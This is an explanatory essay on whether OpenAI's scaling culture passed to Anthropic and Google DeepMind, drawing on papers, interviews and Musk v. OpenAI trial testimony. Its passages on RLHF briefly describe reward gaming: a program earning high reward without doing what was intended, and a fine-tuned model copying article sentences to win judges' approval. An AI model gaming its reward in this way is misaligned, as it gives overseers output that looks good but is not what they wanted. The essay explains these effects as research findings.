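# Did OpenAI's scaling culture shape Google DeepMind and Anthropic? The evidence from staff moves, papers and testimony

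## The claim, the laboratories and what scaling means

Scaling means improving an AI model by giving it more adjustable numbers and training it with more computing power on more data. OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, made scaling its main strategy between about 2017 and 2020, when most AI researchers were suspicious of the idea. Several people who worked on scaling there later joined or founded competitors. The influence claim is that these people, from OpenAI's safety and research teams, passed their commitment to scaling on to Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded, and to Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

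The journalist Karen Hao gives the fullest version of the claim in *Empire of AI* (2025), her history of OpenAI. She interviewed more than 90 current and former OpenAI executives and employees, according to Deck's review of the book, *The True Threat of OpenAI* (2025). Hao writes that Anthropic came to chase scale as relentlessly as OpenAI did. On DeepMind, she reports that the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving arrived from OpenAI in October 2019 with a memo arguing for large language models. But she also writes that OpenAI's model GPT-3 led DeepMind to move resources, and that ChatGPT caused the later panic at Google. Her account therefore mixes two mechanisms: staff bringing ideas from a previous employer, and executives taking fright at a rival's product, which can happen without anyone changing employer.

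Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the training programme AI Safety Camp, made a more accusatory version of the argument in a 2025 forum essay. He focuses on Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and a circle of colleagues who scaled models at OpenAI before founding, leading or advising Anthropic. He guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a ChatGPT-like product forward by at least a few years. He warns that his analysis is not balanced. He also takes much of the history from Hao's book, so the two are not independent sources.

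In IBM's *Cracking the ‘Empire of AI’*, Hao also traces the outlook to three of OpenAI's leaders. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, believed that a large enough neural network with enough data would develop humanlike intelligence. Sam Altman, the chief executive, saw scaling as the fastest path to dominance, and Greg Brockman, the president, concentrated on the engineering.

### The basic terms

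Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a neural network. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, had 175 billion of them. That was 117 times as many as the version of GPT-2 used for comparison in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern. Tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. In Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), Amodei estimates that 100,000 tokens come to about 75,000 words, the length of a short book.

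Compute is the total arithmetic that training takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). GPT-3 took roughly 3 followed by 23 zeros. Gwern points out that this was only about twice OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. DeepMind had therefore already done large training runs, but it had not yet used that much compute on predicting text.

In pretraining, a model guesses the next token in a huge body of writing, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters to make better guesses likelier. Gwern explains why this might produce something like understanding. A model first learns which letters are common, then which words exist, then grammar. Each step removes some of its errors, and those that remain are rarer and harder to fix, such as treating a character who died ten sentences ago as alive, or predicting that ice cream will melt in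 a freezer. To avoid these errors, a model needs something that works like knowledge of the world. Gwern had long found this argument too neat, since the necessary data might not exist and the necessary computer might be impossibly large, but GPT-3's results convinced him.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its compute, data and parameter count. Jared Kaplan, a physicist who worked part-time at OpenAI, published the best-known set with colleagues in January 2020. DeepMind later corrected their advice on how to divide compute between parameters and data. Error falls predictably, but reducing it takes large increases in compute. Gwern extrapolated that a thousand times GPT-3's compute would cut its error score from about 1.73 to about 1.24, a little over a quarter, but knew of nobody who could say what new abilities would come with the lower score.

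Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, usually comes after pretraining. People compare a model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answers they prefer.

The scaling hypothesis goes well beyond any fitted curve. It is the belief that scaling fairly simple methods is a main route, or the main route, to general intelligence. Amodei wrote an early version in an internal document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which he described to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei*, an interview of February 2026. Clever new techniques matter little, on this view, beside seven factors:

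- the amount of raw compute
- the quantity of data
- the quality and breadth of the data
- the length of training
- a training objective that keeps working at any size
- two matters of numerical stability

The document covered robotics and game-playing as well as language. Amodei dates it to 2017 but also says GPT-1 had just come out then. OpenAI released GPT-1 in June 2018, so his memory may be off by some months. He told Patel that he still holds the hypothesis.

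### Belief, recipe and resources

A laboratory may come to believe that scaling works, learn how to do it, and decide to fund it at different times and because of different influences. People can pick up the belief in a conversation. They can learn the recipe, meaning the network design, data preparation and training settings, from a published paper or from an engineer who already knows it. Funding depends on whoever controls the budget.

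Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that researchers used to tinker, but after scaling laws and GPT-3, everyone suddenly realised they should scale. He said pretraining gave companies a recipe with known ingredients and amounts, and they liked it because it was a low-risk way to invest, whereas money for open-ended research might return nothing. This was a loose remark in a long conversation, but Sutskever credited published work with persuading the industry to scale when he could have credited OpenAI's people.

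In 2020 Gwern wrote that Google Brain and DeepMind had the hardware, budgets and staff but lacked "the courage of their convictions". He doubted that many organisations would change course. In a note dated October 2025, he answered "Roughly, yes" to his own question about whether GPT-3 would start an arms race.

People can also believe in scaling without spending heavily on it. Hao reports that Jeff Dean, then head of Google Research, wanted to pool compute for one giant model after GPT-3, but that Google's leaders would not adopt the plan until ChatGPT alarmed them. Even at Anthropic, spending has not fully matched belief. Amodei still believed in scaling, but Fortune (2026) described the company's spending plans as cautious beside those of the largest cloud companies and reported his explanation that a slight miscalculation could sink the firm.

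### Cause, timing and manner

The claim that OpenAI influenced Anthropic and DeepMind has three versions. The strongest is that neither laboratory would have scaled without OpenAI's people. A weaker version is that both would have scaled anyway, but later. The weakest is that OpenAI's former staff might have shaped how a laboratory scaled, through its training methods or safety rules, even if they had no influence on the decision to scale.

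Hao leans towards the view that OpenAI caused the industry's turn to scaling. She concludes that even in Silicon Valley, other companies and investors did not put unqualified sums into scaling until after ChatGPT. But her explanation rests on features of the company, namely its billionaire founders, its ideology and Altman's gift for raising money, and departing researchers took none of these with them. Her conclusion therefore supports the claim that OpenAI changed the industry much better than the claim that its staff carried the change with them. Ellen's guess of a few years concerns timing, and he offers no calculation for it.

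The test also differs between the two laboratories. Anthropic would not exist without people from OpenAI, so in one sense OpenAI's influence on it is obvious. It is less clear whether Anthropic's founders came to believe in scaling at OpenAI or already believed in it when they arrived. Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman, in *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, that his conviction formed between 2014 and 2017. He had worked at the Chinese company Baidu and at Google Brain before he joined OpenAI in 2016, so part of that period came before OpenAI. For DeepMind, the question is whether OpenAI influenced it at all, because DeepMind was older, had Google's money and could have scaled language models without hiring anyone from OpenAI.

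### The laboratories

**OpenAI** began in 2015 as a research nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investment, and Microsoft put in $1 billion. Gwern attributed the change to the scaling bet, because a laboratory without a patron like Google had to earn the money for its compute. He also thought OpenAI had little to lose, since it could never have beaten DeepMind at DeepMind's own approach.

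**DeepMind** started in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Gwern attributed a "weak scaling hypothesis" to DeepMind, the view that researchers would have to find the right algorithms for general intelligence piece by piece, with the mammalian brain as a guide, and could then scale each piece up. When DeepMind had a design that scaled, as with its game-playing systems AlphaZero and AlphaStar, it spent heavily. Gwern inferred this from outside the company, largely from what DeepMind published, and the description covers DeepMind no later than 2020.

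**Google Brain** was a separate research group inside Google, and some of its researchers helped invent the Transformer, the network design used in the GPT models. Gwern thought Brain was too practical and short-term to make expensive bets on general intelligence, and that it built some very large models mostly because they might be useful in products such as Google Translate. Amodei and Chris Olah, two future founders of Anthropic, worked at Brain before OpenAI. A third, Tom Brown, left OpenAI for Brain and later returned. Google merged Brain and DeepMind into Google DeepMind in April 2023.

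Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI employees founded **Anthropic** in 2021, and in May of that year it announced $124 million in funding, according to Matuschak's notes in *Anthropic AI*. Dario Amodei told Fortune that the departing group believed more strongly than most of their colleagues that more compute would keep improving models, almost without limit, and that scale alone would not give a model its values. Anthropic's March 2023 strategy statement, *Core Views on AI Safety*, set the aim of speeding up safety work relative to the rest of AI research. It also disclosed that the company had trained its first Claude model in spring 2022 and had at first kept it for safety research.

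### Timeline, 2017 to 2023

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2017 | Google researchers publish the Transformer. Researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind, among them Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and Dario Amodei, jointly publish a paper on RLHF. |
| June 2018 | OpenAI releases GPT-1, which grew out of Alec Radford's work. |
| February 2019 | OpenAI announces GPT-2 and holds back the full model for about nine months. |
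| October 2019 | Geoffrey Irving joins DeepMind from OpenAI. |
| January 2020 | Kaplan and colleagues publish OpenAI's scaling laws. |
| May–June 2020 | OpenAI announces GPT-3, then opens limited access to it for outside developers. |
| Around the end of 2020 | Amodei and several colleagues leave OpenAI. |
| May 2021 | Anthropic announces its first large funding round. |
| December 2021 | DeepMind publishes Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. |
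| March 2022 | DeepMind publishes Chinchilla, a smaller model trained on more data. |
| November–December 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT, and Google's management issues an internal "code red". |
| March 2023 | Anthropic releases Claude to customers. |
| April 2023 | Google merges DeepMind and Google Brain. |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties further scaling to safety measures. |
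| December 2023 | Google DeepMind launches its Gemini models. |

### Why safety researchers were scaling models

Many of the safety researchers at OpenAI also worked on scaling and helped spread it, even though it produces the powerful systems they worry about. In *Building Anthropic*, a recorded conversation that Anthropic published, one of the founders recalls that the scaling work took place within the safety team that Amodei had started. The founders explain that they worked on scaling because forecasts of AI progress would make people take safety seriously, and because the early models were too weak for RLHF.

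The author lists on OpenAI's papers confirm the overlap. Amodei and Brown co-wrote the 2017 RLHF paper, the scaling-law paper and the GPT-3 paper. Nick Joseph, Anthropic's head of training, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that future Anthropic founders did much of the early work on scaling laws, and that this work "somewhat led to GPT-3".

The overlap was partial. Radford started the GPT line, Sutskever championed scale from outside the safety team, and Hao reports that some OpenAI researchers argued for growing the models more gradually. The founders' account of their motives is also weaker evidence than the author lists. They gave it years later, while running a company that sells large models, and had reason to remember scaling as safety work.

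## How influence between laboratories can be traced

OpenAI built very large language models first, and Anthropic and DeepMind followed. OpenAI's influence would explain that order, but so would several other causes. A laboratory can arrive at a rival's strategy in at least four ways.

### Four explanations

Hao's account combines two explanations for why laboratories come to share a view. One is transfer by staff, in which recruits bring beliefs, methods or documents with them. The other is a demonstration effect, in which a laboratory follows a rival's successful paper or product. A third explanation is a common cause, in which an earlier source, such as a shared paper, a shared teacher or a trend in hardware, leads two laboratories to the same view. A fourth is independent discovery, in which a laboratory reaches the view through its own experiments before the rival's work could have influenced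 it. The last two are hard to tell apart in AI because nearly everyone reads the same papers.

If each explanation were true, the evidence should look roughly like this:

| Explanation | Timing | Authorship | Documents | Budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer by staff | The change follows a hire, even without a striking result from a rival | Recruits start the project, and existing staff join later | The recruit argues for the change before managers accept it | Managers give the recruit's project compute after hearing the case for it |
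| Demonstration effect | The change follows a rival's paper or product, whether or not the laboratory hired anyone | Existing staff lead the project | Managers cite the rival's success | Managers suddenly move money from other projects |
| Common cause | Several laboratories change at about the same time | Leaders come from many backgrounds but share earlier influences | Staff at each laboratory cite the same older source | Spending rises at several laboratories together |
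| Independent discovery | The laboratory's own work comes before the rival's result | Long-serving staff lead the project | Staff record their own early experiments | Spending starts before the rival publishes |

The order of public events is often not enough to choose between these explanations. For example, Irving's move to DeepMind and OpenAI's announcement of GPT-3 both came before Gopher. Knowing when DeepMind's managers set aside the compute for Gopher, and what reasons they gave, would help more.

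Another check is to compare laboratories that hired from OpenAI with those that did not. If both groups turned to scaling at the same time, the recruits probably made little difference to the decision, though they may still have shaped how their new colleagues trained the models.

### Why rivals grow alike anyway

*The Iron Cage Revisited*, a 1983 paper by the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, described three pressures that make organisations in the same field similar. Organisations give way to those they depend on, such as governments and funders. When they are unsure what works, they copy peers that seem successful. Their professionals also have similar training and belong to the same networks, so they tend to approach problems in the same way.

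All three pressures plausibly acted on AI laboratories. Large models needed outside money, nobody knew which research approach would lead to general intelligence, and many of the leading researchers had already worked together. DiMaggio and Powell also thought that staff moves helped practices spread. Singh and Agrawal (2010), in *Recruiting for Ideas*, cite DiMaggio and Powell for the view that such moves are a particularly important way for innovations to reach competitors. But staff moves are one of several routes in this theory, so a resemblance between two laboratories is weak evidence for any one route.

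Robert Merton, another sociologist, gave a reason to doubt that any one person or laboratory was necessary for a discovery. In a 1961 paper, *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery*, he argued that several scientists normally make the same discovery independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. Merton thought that many discoveries that appear to be single would also have been multiple, but other scientists working towards them stopped when they learned that someone had already succeeded.

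Once OpenAI had published its scaling laws and GPT-3, nobody could observe when DeepMind or Google Brain would have produced the same results on their own. Merton thought individuals still mattered, because a great scientist could do work that would otherwise have taken many others. That fits the weaker version of the influence claim, that OpenAI's people made scaling happen sooner.

### What happens when firms hire a rival's staff

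Researchers have measured how knowledge moves with employees by using patents, because a patent cites the earlier patents it builds on. Song, Almeida and Wu (2003), in *Learning-by-Hiring*, studied engineers who moved from American firms to firms abroad. They found that a move was more likely to transfer knowledge under three conditions:

- the hiring firm depended less on its own past research
- the engineer's expertise was far from what the firm already knew
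- the engineer worked outside the firm's core technology

Anthropic had no past research when its founders started it, so based on this finding it should have been very open to what they knew. DeepMind is a mixed case because very large language models lay outside the game-playing work it was best known for, but it had a strong research tradition of its own.

*Mobility of Engineers and International Knowledge Transfer* (2003), a companion study by the same researchers, followed 28 semiconductor engineers who left the United States for Korea or Taiwan. After moving, the engineers filed 82 patents containing 572 citations. The researchers matched each cited patent with a comparison patent of the same technical class and about the same date. The engineers' former employers owned 8.39% of the cited patents but only 3.49% of the comparison patents. So the engineers kept building on their former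 employers' work, although more than nine in ten of their citations were to patents owned by others.

The researchers also interviewed people in both countries. Of the 36 people leading development teams at Samsung in 1989, 12 had both earned a graduate degree in the United States and worked for an American company. But Samsung also licensed chip designs from the American company Micron, learned from equipment makers and spent heavily on its own research. In 1983, the year it entered the memory-chip business, it opened the Silicon Valley laboratory that recruited many of its engineers. Much of the hiring therefore seems to have served a strategy that Samsung had already chosen.

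The main difficulty in inferring influence from a hire is that firms recruit people who fit their plans, so a firm may hire an expert and use the expert's ideas because of the same earlier decision. Singh and Agrawal tried to correct for this by looking at what firms did before and after the hire. They matched each of 3,976 patents whose inventors later changed firms with a similar patent whose inventor stayed, then counted how often the hiring firm cited each patent per year.

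| Citations per patent per year | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| Patents by future recruits | 0.0140 | 0.0396 |
| Comparison patents | 0.0051 | 0.0061 |
| Gap | 0.0089 | 0.0335 |

The numbers are small because each covers one firm's citations to one patent in one year. But before the move, the firms were already citing their future recruits almost three times as often as they cited the comparison inventors. Of the 0.0335 gap after the move, 0.0089 existed beforehand, so looking only at the later years would overstate the effect of the hire. In a regression that also allowed for differences between inventors and firms, Singh and Agrawal found that ignoring the earlier years made the effect look 42% too large.

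Even after the correction, Singh and Agrawal's preferred estimate was that hiring an inventor raised the firm's use of that inventor's earlier ideas by 202%. The published version, *Recruiting for Ideas* (2011), put the rise at 219%. A stricter matching method, which paired patents with similar citation histories, gave almost the same result. Singh and Agrawal accept that this does not fully prove causation, since a firm might change its research focus and hire to match at the same time.

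They also found that almost half the increase came from recruits citing their own earlier patents, and only about a third from inventors at the new firm who had never collaborated with the recruit. The recruits' share stayed high for years, even though colleagues had time to absorb the ideas. A firm can therefore use a recruit's ideas without its other staff learning much. Similarly, a former OpenAI researcher who keeps building large models at another laboratory has not necessarily changed anyone else's mind. It would be better evidence of influence if colleagues with no OpenAI background took up the approach.

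Knowledge also flows back to the firm that an employee leaves. *Should auld acquaintance be forgot* (Corredoira and Rosenkopf, 2010) studied 154 semiconductor firms between 1980 and 1995 and found that a firm that lost an employee became more likely to cite the firm that the employee joined. This is presumably because former colleagues stay in touch. If OpenAI and Anthropic came to resemble each other after 2021, some of the influence may have run from Anthropic back to OpenAI.

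None of these studies measured strategy. A patent citation shows that someone used a technical idea, but not how a laboratory decided to spend its budget. The studies make it likely that OpenAI's former staff brought useful methods to their new employers, but they do not show how often a recruit persuades a laboratory to change direction.

### Which evidence deserves most weight

The evidence on AI laboratories comes in several forms. Ranked by how much they can reveal about why a laboratory decided to scale, they are:

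1. Dated internal documents. People wrote these before they knew how things would turn out, so hindsight did not shape them. But the writers often wanted to persuade someone, and outsiders usually see only what a leaker or lawyer selected. A memo like Irving's can prove that he made an argument, but not that DeepMind's managers acted on it.
2. Budgets and compute allocations. These are the best evidence of commitment, since money spent on one project is not available for another. Companies rarely publish them in detail, and their totals may combine the cost of training models with the cost of serving customers.
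3. Sworn testimony. Witnesses face hostile questions and can go to prison for lying. They are still recalling events from years earlier, they answer only what the lawyers ask, and some have fortunes at stake.
4. Author lists. These are public, dated and hard to revise later. They are good evidence of who worked on GPT-3 or Gopher, but weak evidence of who decided to pay for it.
5. Interviews. People can explain motives that they never wrote down, but they pay little penalty for a mistake. Amodei's uncertain dating of his "Big Blob of Compute" document is a harmless example.
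6. Memoirs and critical histories. Their writers have the most freedom to turn scattered events into a single story. When a history like Hao's quotes a dated document, though, that passage deserves the weight of the document.

Testimony about influence counts for more when it does not suit the speaker. An example would be a DeepMind executive crediting a recruit from OpenAI with a change of strategy. Founders have an interest in claiming credit, because investors and recruits have more reason to trust the next prediction of someone who saw early that scaling would work. Critics have an interest in assigning blame, and it is easier to blame a few named researchers than a fall in the price of chips. Leaders of an established laboratory have an interest in saying that they would have scaled up anyway.

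A recent lawsuit shows how hard it can be to prove that a hire brought something from a former employer. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accused OpenAI of stealing its trade secrets. In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case, ruling that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer, Xuechen Li, to misappropriate them, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). According to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, xAI had already revised its complaint once, and the judge did not let it do so again. A historian would look for more than stolen secrets, though, because a researcher can bring a belief in scaling to a new employer without taking any.

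### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a certain hire changed a laboratory's strategy. The reader then learns that the recruit was senior author of the paper on the laboratory's next large model. The probability of this is 80% if the hire changed the strategy, but still 40% if it did not, because a laboratory that had already decided to build a large model would want someone experienced to lead it.

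Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives:

(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.24 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 0.46

The chance that the hire changed the strategy rises only to about 46%, because senior authorship is just twice as likely if the hire changed it as if they did not.

Suppose the reader also finds a dated message in which a manager grants the compute because of the recruit's arguments. Such messages seldom become public, so the reader might put the probability of finding one at 0.3 if the hire changed the strategy and 0.03 if it did not. Although the message was unlikely to turn up in either case, it was ten times more likely if the hire mattered, so the chance that the hire changed the strategy rises from 46% to about 90%.

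The conclusion also depends on the reader's initial estimate. A reader who began at 10% would end at about 18% on the evidence of authorship alone, and one who began at 60% would end at 75%. Readers also can't multiply the odds separately for each piece of evidence when the pieces overlap, as Ellen's and Hao's accounts do.

### What the Musk v. OpenAI trial revealed

The trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, held in Oakland in April and May 2026, put documents and sworn testimony about the company's early years on the public record. Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, accused Altman and Brockman of betraying its charitable mission. An advisory jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge adopted its verdict, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The court therefore did not decide whose version of the history was right.

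Several witnesses dated OpenAI's need for much more compute to 2017, when its system beat a top professional at the video game Dota 2. Altman testified that Musk said right after the win that they had to find far more capital, according to an Associated Press story published by AM 870 The Answer, *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (2026). Sutskever said the victory started the discussion about creating a for-profit company. He told jurors that progress in AI needs a big computer because the brain is a big computer. According to KTVU, Brockman testified that they realised in 2017 that compute was the resource they most needed.

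Brockman also said that OpenAI's computing costs grew from about $30 million in 2017 to tens of billions of dollars in 2026, according to Sina's *OpenAI总裁：今年预计在算力上花费500亿美元* (2026), whose headline puts the 2026 figure at $50 billion. The 2026 figure includes the cost of serving many users, so it exaggerates how much training has grown. The 2017 figure is more useful here because it shows that the $38 million Musk testified he gave OpenAI in total would have paid for little more than one year of computing at the 2017 rate.

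The documents are consistent with the witnesses' accounts of OpenAI's need for money. In a 2018 email to the other founders about competing with Google, Musk wrote, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, recalled that when OpenAI later sought Microsoft's backing, it said its systems would become far more powerful with more data and computing resources. He said most people at Microsoft were very sceptical.

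This testimony is good evidence that OpenAI's leaders wanted far more compute before it released GPT-1 in 2018. It does not show that they had already settled on language models, since the Dota system learned by reinforcement learning, a method based on trial and error. It also weakens the idea that OpenAI's commitment to scaling came only from the safety team, because the people pressing for money were Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. Sutskever had come from Google and may have brought some of his belief in scale with him, in which case part of the influence first ran from Google to OpenAI.

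The witnesses had reasons to shape their accounts. Musk owned a competitor, and his lawyer put Brockman's stake in OpenAI at $30 billion. OpenAI's defence was also stronger if the cost of computing had forced it to seek investors. Brockman's private journal helps correct for this. In August 2017 he wrote that one possible arrangement would take him to $1 billion, which he would be unlikely to volunteer in an interview. The journal was already public when the trial began, according to The Verge's running list of exhibits, *Evidence exhibits elon musk sam altman openai trial* (2026). The exhibits go back to a plan for an AI laboratory that Altman sent Musk in June 2015.

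Other emails show what direct evidence of influence through staff can look like. After losing confidence in OpenAI, Musk wrote that he would try to "move people from OpenAI to Tesla" and asked an ally to stay close to OpenAI to "keep info flowing". A similar message from a DeepMind manager would be much stronger evidence than any author list.

Josh Achiam, a safety researcher who became OpenAI's chief futurist, testified that he had challenged Musk at a staff meeting in February 2018 because Musk seemed to want to race towards general intelligence. Musk called him a jackass. Amodei then gave Achiam a golden jackass trophy, inscribed with the advice never to stop being a jackass for safety. Achiam has a stake in OpenAI worth more than $50 million, so he is not a neutral witness against Musk. But if Achiam is right about the trophy, Amodei was publicly siding with a critic of racing when, by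 his own account, he already believed in scaling.

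## OpenAI's safety team and the making of GPT-2 and GPT-3

Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016 to work on safety. Within about three years he was arguing that the company should use ten thousand new chips to train a single language model. The safety work led to the language models in steps, and papers from the time record most of them.

### Human feedback on toy tasks

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to do whatever earns the most reward. Defining the reward is easy for a video game that keeps score, but nobody knows how to write a formula for a well-scrambled egg. If the formula is only roughly right, the program may earn a high score without doing what anyone wanted.

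*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) replaced the formula with human comparisons. A person watched two one- to two-second clips of the program's behaviour and picked the better one. A second neural network, the reward predictor, learned to guess these choices, and the program learned to maximise the predicted reward.

To connect rewards with choices, the researchers added up the predicted reward over each clip. If the totals for clips A and B are R(A) and R(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is:

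e^R(A) ÷ (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

With totals of 2 and 1, for example, the chance is about 73%. Chess rating systems turn the gap between two players' ratings into a chance of winning in much the same way. The researchers also assumed a 10% chance that the person answered at random, because people make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious.

The program learned to play Atari games and move simulated robots with at most a few hours of human feedback. After about an hour of it, a simulated robot could do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to describe in a formula.

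Christiano and Amodei of OpenAI wrote this paper with Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg of DeepMind, which Legg co-founded. The sixth author, Tom Brown, gave only a personal email address. DeepMind therefore knew the method first-hand more than two years before it hired Irving, so its later use of RLHF is weak evidence that staff moves brought the method from OpenAI. But DeepMind could not have learned to scale language models from this paper, because the experiments involved none.

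The method in Christiano and colleagues' paper served both capabilities and safety from the start. Ellen treats the paper as work on capabilities because its opening lines are about making AI systems useful and saving human effort. That reading fits the abstract, but the introduction also connects the problem to worries that AI systems' objectives will not match human values, and it cites a 2016 safety paper by Amodei.

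### From backflips to language

Amodei's colleagues had other safety ideas that they could not test on simulated robots. One was debate, in which two AI systems argue about a question and a human judges who is right. Irving told the interviewer Daniel Filan in 2022, in *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, that he, Christiano and Amodei had studied such methods as thought experiments and small mathematical models. They then wanted to try them with people, who talk through problems in language.

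Amodei gave Hao much the same reason in 2019, saying he wanted a model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". This is unusually good evidence of motive, because Amodei said it before Anthropic existed and Irving repeated it while working for a competitor.

Radford's GPT-1 made language models look promising, but it was too limited for this purpose. Hao reports that Radford and Amodei then worked together on GPT-2. Radford collected a larger and more varied dataset, while Amodei and other safety researchers trained progressively larger models, up to 1.5 billion parameters.

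GPT-2's broader training data mattered as well as its larger size. Amodei told Patel that GPT-1 had learned from a narrow body of fiction, and that getting better at predicting fiction did not help it much with other text. For GPT-2, OpenAI collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Amodei recalled that when he gave GPT-2 a list of house sizes and prices, it continued the pattern, doing a crude version of the statistical method called linear regression without having been trained to.

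He told Patel that in 2019 he still saw only about a 50% chance that scaling would lead to very powerful AI, though he thought almost everyone else's estimate was much lower.

In September 2019 the safety researchers combined human feedback with a language model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Its eight authors included Radford as well as Amodei, Brown, Christiano and Irving. People chose among four possible continuations of a text, and a reward predictor learned from their choices.

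Ziegler and colleagues then trained the model on a modified reward:

reward = r − β × log(π ÷ ρ)

Here r is the predicted human judgement, π is the probability the newly trained model gives to a piece of text, and ρ is the probability the original model gave to it. The number β sets the size of the penalty for drifting from the original model. Without a penalty, the model could learn to produce nonsense that the reward predictor happened to score highly.

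The penalty also helps explain why the team wanted a stronger model to start from. This kind of training mostly steers a model towards things it can already write. If the original model almost never produces a sensible remark about human values, there is very little for feedback to reinforce.

The method did well on style. After only 5,000 comparisons, people preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 86% of the time. For summaries, the model had learned after 60,000 comparisons to copy whole sentences from the article. People liked these summaries better than ones written by humans, but not better than the article's first three sentences.

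Ziegler and colleagues had told the people comparing summaries to penalise mistakes but not copying, and copying is an easy way to avoid mistakes. Some of those people may also have used copying as a quick check for accuracy. Judging text is hard in any case, and on two of the tasks the authors agreed with one another only about 60% of the time. They did not blame the copying on the size of the model, and a larger model would not by itself have fixed unclear instructions or disagreement among judges.

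### Scaling laws as an internal forecast

Meanwhile, another group under Amodei was studying what larger models would be able to do. Hao reports that this project followed earlier work on how quickly the field was increasing its use of compute. Policymakers would learn little from that growth unless someone could also estimate how much it improved the models.

For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained networks ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Error fell smoothly as the models, the datasets and the compute grew, and each doubling of parameters cut it by about 5% when data was plentiful. The shape of the network hardly mattered within wide limits. A short, wide network came within 3% of the error of one with the same proportions as GPT-2.

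Kaplan and Sam McCandlish led the research, and Amodei guided it. Kaplan, McCandlish, Amodei and Brown, four of the ten authors, later co-founded Anthropic. Radford, another author, worked on the text data and the software. Kaplan and colleagues thanked Sutskever, Christiano and Olah for discussions and comments on drafts.

OpenAI used the findings before it built GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, includes a list of contributions that credits Kaplan and McCandlish with first predicting that a giant language model would keep improving, and with using scaling laws to help decide how large the model and its dataset should be. This is strong evidence of their role inside OpenAI, because the whole team put its name to the paper shortly before several members became competitors.

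The forecast was for prediction error, and Kaplan and colleagues cautioned that researchers still had to find out whether lowering it would make models better at useful tasks. The largest model they had tested had 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3 would be more than a hundred times that size.

### Ten thousand chips

Microsoft's investment made a much larger model possible, and GPT-2 helped OpenAI secure it. Hao reports that Bill Gates was the last person at Microsoft who needed convincing. OpenAI's success at Dota 2 had not excited him, and he saw little use for a robotic hand that could solve a Rubik's Cube. He wanted a model that could digest books and answer questions about science. In April 2019 a few OpenAI researchers flew to Seattle and showed him a larger version of GPT-2, which impressed him just enough for the deal to go ahead.

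So OpenAI had a financial reason to pursue language models as well as a safety reason. This fits DiMaggio and Powell's argument that organisations face pressure to adapt to those they depend on for money.

Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with 10,000 Nvidia V100 chips, then the most powerful available for training neural networks. Amodei wanted to use all of them at once for the next model. At the time, researchers considered a model large if it took a few dozen chips to train. Many colleagues doubted the plan would work, and some argued that increasing the size gradually would be more scientific and predictable.

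Amodei won the argument, and OpenAI soon promoted him to vice-president of research. A profile in Big Technology (2025) reports that the GPT-3 project used 50–60% of the company's compute and cost tens of millions of dollars. This use of resources is the clearest sign that OpenAI had committed to scaling as well as believing in it. Training GPT-3 took on the order of a hundred times as much compute as training GPT-2, according to Brown and colleagues' figures.

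Ellen argues that without the safety researchers' work on GPT-2, Microsoft might not have invested, and OpenAI might have run out of compute. The story about Gates makes this plausible. It also suggests that other people at OpenAI would have had a strong reason to build a larger language model even if Amodei had refused, although they might have built it later or made it smaller.

### Why a safety team wanted larger models

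The people involved have given four reasons for thinking that scaling would help safety.

**Models were too weak for RLHF.** In the founders' recording that Anthropic published, Amodei says this was "the whole reason for scaling these models up". Olah immediately adds a different reason and Amodei agrees, so "whole" was an exaggeration. Amodei's 2019 remark to Hao and the paper by Ziegler and colleagues confirm that the wish to use human feedback on better models was real. But it does not explain GPT-3's size very well. Human feedback already worked for some tasks on a model with 774 million parameters, and nobody had shown that harder tasks required 175 billion. Brown and colleagues also reported GPT-3's results without further training on human feedback.

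Ellen objects that the team used RLHF mainly to make models better behaved in fairly superficial ways, which companies would have done anyway to satisfy customers and regulators, and that the method also made the models easier to sell. Irving partly answered this objection when Filan raised a similar worry. He agreed that his work could speed up AI and called this a trade-off he had chosen to make. But he thought people would need methods for checking what AI systems do as those systems become harder to understand, and that he could not develop such methods without some gains in capability.

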